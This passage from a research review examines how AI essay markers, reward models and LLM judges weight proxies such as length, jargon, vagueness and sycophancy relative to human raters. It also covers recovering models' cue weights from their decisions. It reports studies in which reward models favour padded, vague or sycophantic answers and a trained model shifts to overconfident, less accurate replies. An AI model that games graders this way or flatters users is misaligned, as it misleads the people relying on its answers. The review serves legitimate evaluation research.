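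Wu and Xiao list other limitations. The simulation is a simplified prediction task, the naming experiment uses one set of words, and the hospital test covers one model and one dataset. An unseen system message accompanied every request to Sonnet and may have interacted with how the fields appeared. They tested no people, so the tendency to treat order as a sign of need may not be unique to language models.

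An audit can also miss reliance because its prompts differ from those in use. In a separate set of six-field cases without examples, Sonnet's reliance on useless proxies was 13.9 points. An audit that left the proxies out of the prompt would have missed all of it, and one that used the social names would have found 5.6 points, an understatement of about 8. Giving some cases more weight in the average, a standard correction for an unrepresentative sample, cannot fix either error because the prompts lack the necessary information.

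### Do models adjust to reliability elsewhere?

Research on perception supplies another standard, which weights each cue by its reliability. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the position of a marker on a line, from text, an image or both. If the errors from the two sources are independent, the best weight on the text is

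w_text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

where each σ² is the variance of the errors that the model makes with that source alone. If errors from the image are typically twice as large as those from the text, the text should receive 0.8 of the weight and the image 0.2. The formula would mislead for overlapping cues, such as the length and substance of an essay, whose errors are unlikely to be independent.

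Ma and colleagues found that capable models often adjusted in the right direction when the image became blurred or the context changed. But GPT-5 Mini, which was almost perfect with text alone, combined text and images inefficiently. The study's consistency score records only the direction of each adjustment, so a model that made a twentieth of the ideal adjustment would receive full credit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared the weight each model gave the image with the ideal weight, and found that the two rose together in all six models tested. When the experimenters removed a ruler from the image, however, five of the models almost ignored the image, giving it an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07 where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20.

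Results for evidence presented in text are also mixed. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) measured how far 14 language models changed their predictions after three examples that broke an apparent pattern. The models scored between 0.09 and 0.43 on a scale where Bayesian learners scored above 0.80 unless their priors nearly ruled out a richer pattern. But in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 stayed close to a Bayesian reference when the prompt stated how reliable a description of the task was. Both models reasoned before answering, whereas Wu and Xiao ran Sonnet and Qwen without reasoning in their main comparison. Reasoning is unlikely to be the only relevant difference, since GPT-5.6 Terra reasoned in the repeated runs and its slope was still only 0.28. Another is that a model told the reliability does not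 have to estimate it from examples.

### Cues that people can manipulate

Even a weight that matches the evidence exactly can be the wrong one, because people may change their behaviour once a cue counts. *Strategic Classification* (2015) calls this gaming and connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what a decision maker should do about it. In their model a person's observed behaviour is

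x = η + mβγ

where η is what the person would do without any incentive and is also what the decision maker wants to know. The weight that the decision maker puts on x is β, the person's ability to game the rule is γ, and m is how easy the behaviour is to manipulate. If x is the length of an essay, mβγ is the padding, which grows with the reward for length.

Suppose gaming ability is unrelated to η and m²Var(γ) equals Var(η). The error, as a share of the variance in η, is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from giving genuine differences too little weight, and the second from rewarding padding. A regression on essays written under the rule would give a weight of 1/(1 + β²).

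- A naive grader fits the rule to essays from before anyone had a reason to pad, and sets β to 1. Once pupils respond, the error is 1, the same as if the grader had ignored length.
- A grader who keeps refitting the rule to new essays settles at a weight of 0.68, where the regression recommends the weight already in use. The error is 0.32.
- The error is lowest, at 0.29, with a weight of 0.59. Pupils now pad less, so length is more informative and the regression recommends 0.74.

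An auditor who compared the best of these graders with the regression would therefore report a shortfall. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below the refitted one under broader conditions. In their illustration, the best weight is 0.6, the refitted weight is 0.7 and the regression weight is 0.75. The grader gains the advantage only if it commits to the lower weight, even though the essays in hand seem to justify a higher one. A bank in a competitive market may be unable to do this, because rivals that use credit data more fully would take its best customers.

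### Cues whose validity changes

A cue can also lose its validity without anyone gaming a particular judge. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined complex writing as a sign of good research, using three large repositories of scientific preprints. Among papers written without AI, more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue. Among papers that showed signs of AI assistance, the association reversed. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The study is observational, its detector of AI assistance uses only abstracts and makes mistakes, and publication is an imperfect measure of quality. If the reversal is real, a standard fitted to papers from before 2023 would give complex writing a weight with the wrong sign for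 many later papers.

Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, separate validity from utilization. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models came into wide use, workers who tailored their proposals closely to the job advertisement were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers valued this tailoring, and an increase of one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 lower. Once language models were widely used, tailoring no longer predicted completion. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the site introduced an AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%, with a larger fall among experienced employers. The correlation between workers' reputation scores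 and being contacted rose by 22%. The employers relied less on a cue that was losing its value, whereas the models in Wu and Xiao's experiment hardly adjusted their use of a cue when its value changed between prompts.

Using every informative cue is the best policy on average if future cases resemble past ones. As *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) explains, a predictor trained for average performance will also use cues whose relation to the answer varies between settings, and it may then do badly in many of those settings. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give an exact expression for the cost. They divide a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the outcome y that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. If h is the prediction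 and h̄ is the average prediction for cases with the same core part, the squared error in deployment is

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the error added by relying on the spurious cue. Expanding the square also gives a third term, 2E[(h − h̄)(h̄ − y)], but it is zero because, among cases with the same core part, h differs from h̄ only through the spurious cue, which is no longer related to y.

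In the earlier essay example, substance is the core part and correlates with length at 0.5, so 75% of the variation in length is independent of substance (1 − 0.5²). If length stops adding anything to substance, a grader who predicts quality with a weight of b on length adds 0.75b² to the squared error. With the originally correct weight of 0.1, the added error is 0.0075, less than 1% of the variance in quality. With a weight of 0.4, it is 0.12. Because the added error grows with the square of the weight, a small weight on an unstable cue retains useful information at little risk, but a large weight is dangerous.

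The result holds only if the cue loses all the information it added to the core part. If length keeps a correct weight of c, the same algebra gives a net loss of 0.75b(b − 2c), which is negative whenever b is between zero and 2c. In the original population, where c is 0.1, a grader could therefore give length up to twice its correct weight and still do better than the same grader with that reliance averaged out. Overweighting the cue is always less accurate than weighting it correctly, but moderate overweighting can be better than ignoring the cue.

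Tanaka and colleagues tested the effect with small predictive models, not language models. The models predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the solutions' scores without changing their order cannot affect which algorithm wins. However, the stretching changed 23 of the 59 features that the predictive model used. The model explained 85% of the variance in the outcome on the original problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to the 36 unaffected features explained 45% on both.

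The unstable features thus helped while the scale stayed the same and hurt once it changed. They do not perfectly fit the definition of a spurious cue, because some of their information survived the stretching. The comparison between 23% and 45% depends on the 24 functions the researchers used to build their problems. When they allowed for a different choice of functions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the fall from 85% remained clear.

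### Cues that a rule forbids

Law or fairness may rule out a cue however well it predicts. Wu and Xiao leave that decision to the setting in which people use the model, but their results show why people cannot make it on statistical grounds alone. At the strongest level, the learner did what the examples supported, and it was still 23 points more likely to choose a patient whose proxy values were typical of group 1 than the same patient with values typical of group 0. For a model with the same examples, a gap of about 23 points is appropriate if a hospital may use those fields, but if a rule forbids their use, the standard is zero and the whole gap is excess. Some credit decisions fall under a ban on the protected attribute alone, which does not settle how much weight a model may give the fields that track it.

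## Do AI graders use proxies more than human graders do?

Unlike with Wu and Xiao's simulated patients, nobody knows the true rule for essays, spoken answers or chatbot replies, so researchers usually compare AI graders with human ones. They have the most evidence about automated markers, which score a piece of work as an examiner would, and preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers also use preference models, then called reward models, to train chatbots, so a proxy that raises the model's score can become part of how a chatbot writes.

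### Length in spoken English tests

*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) analyses recordings from an online platform where learners practise spoken English. Each part of a learner's test had a human score from 1 to 6. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two AI graders on human scores for this task, one that reads a transcript of the speech and one that works directly from the audio. The third grader, a general language model called Qwen2.5-72B, scored the transcripts without this training. The table shows rank correlations on the evaluation recordings.

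| Scores from | Word count | Speaking time | Speech-recognition confidence | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiners | 0.659 | 0.450 | 0.657 | |
| Fine-tuned text grader | 0.872 | | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Untuned language model | 0.733 | | 0.719 | 0.755 |
| Fine-tuned audio grader | 0.780 | 0.705 | 0.514 | 0.612 |

Lower noise raises a grader's correlation with every cue, so the high correlations with word count do not prove excess reliance. Speech-recognition confidence, the average certainty with which a program identified each word, helps to test this explanation because it predicts the human scores as well as word count does. If lower noise had raised the text grader's correlation with word count from 0.659 to 0.872, it should have raised the correlation with confidence by a similar proportion. Instead, the text grader's correlation with confidence stayed at 0.653, and the audio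 grader's fell to 0.514.

The control is imperfect because the text grader has no access to pronunciation, so it might miss some of what makes a speaker easy to recognise. But the untuned model's scores, based on the same kind of transcript, correlated with confidence at 0.719, so the transcripts do carry the relevant information.

Word count and confidence correlate at 0.446, so the two-cue formula from the essay example gives them rough weights of 0.46 and 0.45 for the examiners, 0.73 and 0.33 for the fine-tuned text grader, and 0.51 and 0.49 for the untuned model. The calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and leaves out every other cue, but it suggests that the untuned model used the two cues in almost the same proportion as the examiners. Gao and colleagues see some bias towards long answers in the untuned model's scores. Lower noise could explain most of that bias, but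 not the fine-tuned grader's results.

Fine-tuning may have taught the text grader to rely on length. Gao and colleagues suggest that the untuned model had no opportunity to learn shortcuts specific to the task. But the two models are very different, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Both models agreed with the examiners about equally (0.758 and 0.755), so the agreement scores did not reveal the text grader's reliance on length.

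### Penalising the correlation

To reduce the reliance, Gao and colleagues changed what the fine-tuned graders learn to minimise:

L = −ρ(ŷ, y) + λ ρ(ŷ, z)

Here ŷ denotes the grader's scores, y the human scores, z the proxy and ρ the rank correlation. The first term rewards agreement with the examiners. The second penalises agreement with the proxy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary training methods cannot optimise rank correlation directly because ranks change in jumps, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. The method works even if the grader never receives word count as a separate input, because the researchers can count the words themselves and compare the counts with the scores.

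Gao and colleagues describe two ways to set λ. The human-alignment setting lowers the grader's correlation with the proxy to the examiners' level. This took a λ of about 0.13 for the text grader and word count, and about 0.17 for the audio grader and speaking time. They describe the text grader's accuracy at this setting as still competitive and the audio grader's loss of accuracy as moderate. The malpractice-suppression setting uses a larger λ, which reduces reliance on the proxy further but makes accuracy fall more steeply. The correlation with speech-recognition confidence barely changed until the penalty was strong, which suggests the penalty mostly affected length and cues closely related to it.

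A grader can match the examiners' correlation with word count without matching their weights. On the rough two-cue figures, a grader with the examiners' relative weights and the original text grader's consistency would correlate with word count at about 0.78. Forcing the correlation down to the examiners' 0.66 therefore probably makes the grader give word count less relative weight than the examiners do. A test designer may still want that, since candidates can learn to talk longer to raise their scores.

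Gao and colleagues describe a 2002 attempt to trick an essay-scoring program, in which the most successful entry repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The program gave it the highest possible score, while a human reader gave it the lowest. Newer systems may not share this weakness. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that duplicated text generally lowered a language-model grader's scores, and that padding with meaningless text had little effect on them.

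### Why essay graders seem to use length less

Untuned models that score school essays show the opposite pattern. In the collection where human scores correlated with essay length at 0.73, Rangel and Davalos found that the scores from 18 open-weight models had a median correlation with length of 0.42, and none exceeded 0.51. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower.

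Whether AI or human graders use proxies more depends on the essays and on how humans scored them. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports correlations with essay length for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, on three essay collections.

| Collection | Human scores | Model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: American school essays, one overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS: learners of English, three separate traits | 0.37 | 0.39 |
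| ELLIPSE: learners of English, six separate traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The human correlations vary much more than the model's, so whether the model appears to use length too little or too much depends mainly on which human scores it is compared with.

Noise is a serious alternative explanation for the models' low correlations with length on the American essays. The median model's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.53, and the human scores correlated with length at 0.73. A grader that copied the human scores and added random error until the correlation fell to 0.53 would correlate with length at 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39, slightly below the 0.42 that Rangel and Davalos observed. The expected value rises to 0.52 if we also correct for error in the human scores, using the agreement of 0.745 between raters as a rough estimate of their reliability. The models may give length somewhat less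 weight than people do, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 0.42 and 0.73 suggests.

Noise probably isn't the full explanation. The correlation between length and human scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 across seven essay topics, and the correlation between length and the models' scores did not vary with it. Models agreed best with people on the topics where the human scores depended least on length. These figures also exclude the strongest models. Rangel and Davalos tried four proprietary models on only 50 essays, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, agreed with the human raters about as well as human raters agree with one another (0.748 without calibration, 95% interval 0.588 to 0.853).

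### Preference models and rewritten answers

Longer answers tend to differ in other ways too, so correlations in natural answers don't isolate the effect of length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these features by rewriting answers. They studied length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite an answer to have more of it, then to rewrite the result to have less. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other, so any traces left by rewriting should appear in both.

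Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from a public site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged four of the features, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, so the human standard for vagueness is less independent.

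Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. They preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Three general language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

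These percentages show the direction of a preference better than its size. If two answers differed only in length, a model that gave length a tiny positive weight would choose the longer one every time, while people who saw little difference might split evenly. The gap between 60% and 34% therefore does not measure how much more weight the models give to length. It does show that the models often favoured extra length that most people disliked, which is an error in the direction of the preference.

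### What the training data taught

The reward models had learned from a large collection of answer pairs in which people had chosen one answer and rejected the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

The jargon result shows the difference between simple and partial validity. Among ordinary answers, judges chose those with more jargon slightly more often, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms. But when a rewrite added jargon and changed little else, people usually preferred the plain version. A model that learned the simple association would reward jargon even when it makes an answer worse. The two results came from different questions and judges, so the comparison supports this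 explanation but doesn't prove it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. The accepted answer remained the preferred one, so the retraining data included many examples in which only the worse answer had the feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

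| Feature | Preference for the altered answer | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The retraining pairs always placed the added feature in the losing answer, which trained the models to penalize it rather than weigh it correctly. That works for features people dislike, but the models already relied on structure about as much as people did, so penalizing it risks making them rely on it too little.

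Removing one proxy can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

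Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a real correction from such a shift, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The damage may appear only in the new answers that a model writes to score well with the altered grader. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct preference learning, and none reported the evidence needed to rule this out. The same concern applies to the spoken English penalty, whose correlation with speech-recognition confidence stayed steady on existing recordings, because candidates who learned about the new marker might speak differently.

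### When people follow the proxy too

In all these comparisons, human judgement is the reference standard, but people may overuse the same cues. In the earlier population of essays, quality = 0.6 × substance + 0.1 × length + noise. If the human raters unwittingly add another 0.3 × length to every score, length correlates at 0.61 with their scores but at only 0.40 with quality. The table compares two graders that make no random errors.

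| Weights on substance and length | Agreement with human scores | Agreement with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1, as in quality | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 and 0.4, as in the human scores | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The grader that copies the raters' habit agrees more with the human scores but judges quality less accurately. A tester who saw only those scores would choose the wrong grader and report that the better one fell short. Adding more raters would not help, because averaging removes individual errors but leaves a habit that all the raters share. The shared habit also makes the raters agree more with one another, so their scores look more reliable.

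It is hard to tell how far real human scores suffer from this problem. Human scores could correlate strongly with length because of the raters' habit, as Rangel and Davalos caution, or because longer essays really are better. Votes on *compar:IA*, a French government website where visitors choose between chatbot answers, are similarly ambiguous. The *compar:IA* (2026) report lists length and style among the influences that may bias votes, and attributes many such effects more to human tendencies than to labelling mistakes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were consistently but only slightly longer than those they rejected.

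People do not reward length regardless of quality. They mostly rejected the lengthened answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, and 37 copies of the same paragraphs did not fool the human reader. But obvious padding is easy to spot. An examiner who notices a repeated paragraph may still give a long, fluent and mediocre essay more credit than it deserves.

One response is to test graders on cases where people did not follow the proxy. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects real pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, but people preferred the shorter one. These conflict cases can expose a model that follows length but, like the padded essays described earlier, they cannot show how much a grader should rely on length.

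### Criteria that do not depend on taste

A criterion is independent if it doesn't rely on an impression that the proxy might have influenced. Correctness in mathematics is a simple example, since an answer is right or wrong however long its explanation is. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171 words, then replaced the correct answer with a version of about 477 words. A model that judged only correctness would choose the right answer equally often in both conditions.

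None of the five did. An older model did no better than chance at choosing between the normal-length answers, but it picked the correct answer much more often when that answer was long, so its reliance on length could be mistaken for mathematical skill in that test. Several newer models made the opposite error, choosing the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A comparison with human preferences might have missed this overcorrection, since people often dislike needless length too.

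The same study used questions with known answers to test how often reward models defer to the user. A user's suggestion is often a good cue, so the researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly without one, where following a wrong suggestion could not help. The five models still agreed with wrong suggestions 24 to 63% of the time. One model agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones. The older model agreed with 60.2% and 63.3%, so its agreement carried almost no information about whether the user was right. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from the models' internal activity, but they could not reduce harmful agreement this way without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

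Earlier work on problems with checkable answers found that AI judges may respond to how competent a solver seems. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked language models to compare two solutions to mathematical problems. When only one solution was right, the judges did much better if it came from the generally stronger model. If it came from the weaker model, they were often right less than 20% of the time. The judges did not know which model had written each solution, so Stephan and colleagues suspect that a polished style misled them. Simple measures of wording and grammar predicted 70 to 75% of the judges' verdicts. But problems that a strong solver gets wrong are probably hard for the judge too, and a strong solver's mistakes may be more convincing for reasons other than style. The judges are also old by current standards.

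Many recent studies of language models as judges lack an outside criterion for telling whether a judge relies on a cue more than its validity justifies. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer of two news summaries won 74% of the decided comparisons, and 57% when all the summaries were held to a similar length. The longer summaries may have deserved some of those wins because they included more of the article. An irrelevant cue such as position can be tested without an outside criterion, because swapping the order of two summaries cannot change which is better. When four judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for between 24% and 53% of the pairs.

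Judges also differ too much for one to represent the rest. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on a common benchmark, though it used only one rubric and one measure of length difference.

Open-ended work needs more inventive criteria than mathematics does. For spoken English, researchers could ask learners to give directions and record whether listeners reach the right place, so a short, clear answer would score better than a long, confusing one. For essays, specialists could check whether the evidence supports each claim, reading passages separately so that they don't see the essay's length. Both measures leave out some of what examiners value, such as style or organisation, but they would still be useful alongside ordinary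 human scores. If length predicted the examiners' scores much better than it predicted these results, there would be reason to suspect that examiners give length too much weight, and to stop treating their reliance on it as the target for an AI grader.

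## Can a model's cue weights be recovered from its decisions?

Studies of AI graders usually examine one or two proxies that the researchers already suspect. Policy capturing estimates the weights of every recorded cue at once. It requires only the cases and the model's answers, so an outsider can apply it to a model whose internal workings are secret. But the estimated weights describe a pattern in the decisions, and different ways of deciding can produce the same pattern.

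### Policy capturing on a language model

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used a four-step procedure based on the lens model to examine whether a language model that stands in for a court or a bank weighs the facts as that organisation did.

1. Code each case as a list of cues. A feature such as a long delay becomes 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the researchers rescale all the cues to have the same spread.
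2. Give the model a structured profile of each case and record its decision.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the model's decisions from the cues, and fit the same regression to the organisation's records.
4. Compare the two lists of weights.

The decisions are yes or no, so the third step uses logistic regression, where p is the probability of a yes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + … + b_k x_k

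With many cues and few cases, the estimated weights can become extreme. Weller and Barkett therefore add a ridge penalty, λ(b_1² + … + b_k²), to the error that the regression minimises, which pulls the weights towards zero. They compare the two lists by cosine similarity:

cos = Σ b_org b_model / (√Σ b_org² × √Σ b_model²)

The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Matching (G) in the lens model equation is similar, but it compares the two weighted sums and so reflects correlations among the cues. Grader B in the earlier essay example had a G of 0.76, but the cosine similarity between B's weights and the weights for quality is only 0.43. The cosine shows a misplaced weight more clearly, but it is also more sensitive to errors in the weights estimated by the regression.

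### Human rights cases

The first study used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 features, grouped into families such as delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then decided the cases.

Cosine similarity between the models' cue weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Three models scored above 0.82 and four scored below 0.1, and neither price nor general benchmark performance predicted which models scored high. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cues, and its descriptions of the cases may fit its own decisions better than other models' decisions. Any resulting advantage is probably small, because Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 scored almost as high.

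Similarity to the court's weights correlated with accuracy, measured as agreement with the court, at r = 0.85. The thirty data points are not independent, because they come from ten models under three sets of instructions. Some association is also inevitable, because both measures come from the same decisions and the lens model equation makes achievement rise with matching. The court's weights also describe its decisions only roughly. When Weller and Barkett compared a case with a violation to one without, the court's weighted sum ranked the pair correctly about 71% of the time, so the 45 features leave out much of what decided the cases.

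Weller and Barkett then told the models the court's policy, describing each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator according to its fitted weight. Similarity to the court rose for eight of the ten models, and three of the gains were statistically significant. GPT-5.4-nano rose by 0.91, to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.68, to about 0.63. Models that already resembled the court had little room to improve. In another condition, they showed each model how its own weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.76, but Grok 4.1 Fast lost 0.35.

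These gains show that some models can follow a list of weights. They don't show that the models learned how the court reasons, because the list came from the same regression that defined the target.

### Credit records

The second study used the German Credit data, 1,000 loan records from a German bank with 20 attributes each. Weller and Barkett compared five models on 600 of these records, half labelled good risks and half bad.

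| Model | Similarity | Similarity after learning the policy | Accuracy | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.21 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.08 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | −0.06 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

A regression on the bank's records reached 71.5% accuracy. The models were close to 50%, which a model could get on this balanced set by rejecting everyone, so their similar accuracy is weak evidence of how they decided. The percentages correspond to 33 approvals by DeepSeek, 24 of them good risks, and 408 by GPT-5.4-mini, about 199 of them good risks. DeepSeek chose fairly well among the few borrowers it approved, while GPT-5.4-mini's approvals were no better than chance.

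Similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.77 here, but only at 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. Weighted sums of the attributes predicted the models' decisions well, so noise in those decisions was not the main problem. Instructions did little to help. When the researchers told Grok that it approved too few borrowers compared with a base rate of 70%, it approved 99.5%.

Weller and Barkett also calculated the share of total weight in each list that went to legally protected attributes. In the regression on the bank's records, the share was 0.16 for a field that combines sex with marital status and 0.13 for foreign-worker status. The models averaged 0.08 and 0.11, respectively. After the models learned the policy, their average share for the borrower's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and for loan duration from 0.06 to 0.18. The share for foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed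 the same in Grok, while the share for sex and marital status hardly changed.

Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may resist using protected attributes, but they also consider that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy at all. Their measure can't distinguish between these explanations because they rescale each vector of weights to a fixed length. When some attributes' shares grow, another's must shrink, even if the model treats that attribute exactly as before.

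### Decisions and outcomes

The credit labels record whether borrowers complied with their contracts, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, adds that everyone in the sample had already received a loan. Weller and Barkett instead treat the labels as the bank's past decisions, which may encode discrimination by its loan officers.

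The bank's weights therefore estimate cue validity among borrowers, not how loan officers used the cues. A weight on foreign-worker status does not show that the officers discriminated. If they had demanded stronger finances from foreign workers, those who got loans might have repaid more reliably, and the weight would favour them. The 70% base rate is not an approval rate either, because whoever compiled the sample deliberately included a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank had.

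The court data, by contrast, do record decisions, but no independent criterion shows which were right. A model that resembles the court may have learned sound law or the court's habits.

Weller and Barkett attribute the contrast between the two studies to the stability of the norms behind them. The court applies a public and fairly settled standard, while old credit records reflect contested social judgements. Errors in the credit data more simply explain at least part of the contrast. The original release reverses the coding of foreign-worker status, so fewer than 5% of borrowers appear to be German. One code in the field for sex and marital status covers both non-single women and single men, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from that code.

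Wrong descriptions do not change a statistical model's predictions, because it uses only the codes, but a language model reads the descriptions. Weller and Barkett cite the original 1994 release, and if their profiles used its wording, the models were judging many borrowers on false information. Sensible weights could then look unrelated, or even opposed, to the weights that predict repayment.

### Stated and captured weights

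Asking the model what it relied on would be simpler, but Weller and Barkett take results from the credit study as evidence that stated reasoning and behaviour diverge. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although the weight captured from its decisions was small.

Both could be accurate. Foreign-worker status has the same value in more than 95% of the records. A regression can only detect a cue's influence when the cue varies, so it might show little effect even if the model treated that entry as important in almost every file. Rescaling the cues to the same spread also shrinks the weight of a rare feature. If a feature occurs in 5% of cases, its weight will be less than half that of an evenly split feature with the same effect on the decision.

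Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made a cleaner comparison by assigning the weights. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators, based on five attributes with random weights between −100 and 100. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data. They then collected 50 new choices per character from each model and fitted logistic regressions to those choices.

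The captured weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. Regression can therefore recover much of a model's policy when the researcher has recorded every attribute and the true rule is a weighted sum. The correlations fall short of 1 partly because 50 choices give imprecise estimates, and the models may also not have learned the weights exactly.

When Plunkett and colleagues asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute, the answers correlated with the captured weights at 0.54 and 0.50. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls this correlation "faithfulness", whether or not the behaviour matches what the trainers intended. Before training, the models gave answers that correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like doesn't explain the result. Training on accurate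 reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training could have given the models stored facts about their preferences, which they then recited without monitoring how they decide. This matters less for an auditor, who mainly needs accurate reports. But correlation is a poor measure of accuracy when the auditor is checking whether a model relies too much on one proxy. If a model reported every weight at half its true size, the correlation between reported and true weights would be a perfect 1, even though the model understated its use of the proxy by half.

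### When a weight belongs to another cue

Regression recovers cue weights less reliably from ordinary cases, where cues are correlated. If two cues correlate at r, the standard error of each weight is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²), so it is about twice as large when length and substance correlate at 0.9 as at 0.5. From one sample to the next, the regression may shift most of the weight from length to substance, even though the grader has not changed.

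A ridge penalty makes the estimated weights more stable, but partly by spreading weight across correlated cues. Suppose a grader weights substance at 0.8 and ignores length, and the two correlate at 0.9. In a linear regression with a penalty λ equal to a tenth of each cue's variance, the estimated weights are 0.58 on substance and 0.18 on length. Collecting more essays does not remove this error. At a correlation of 0.5, the false weight on length is only 0.04.

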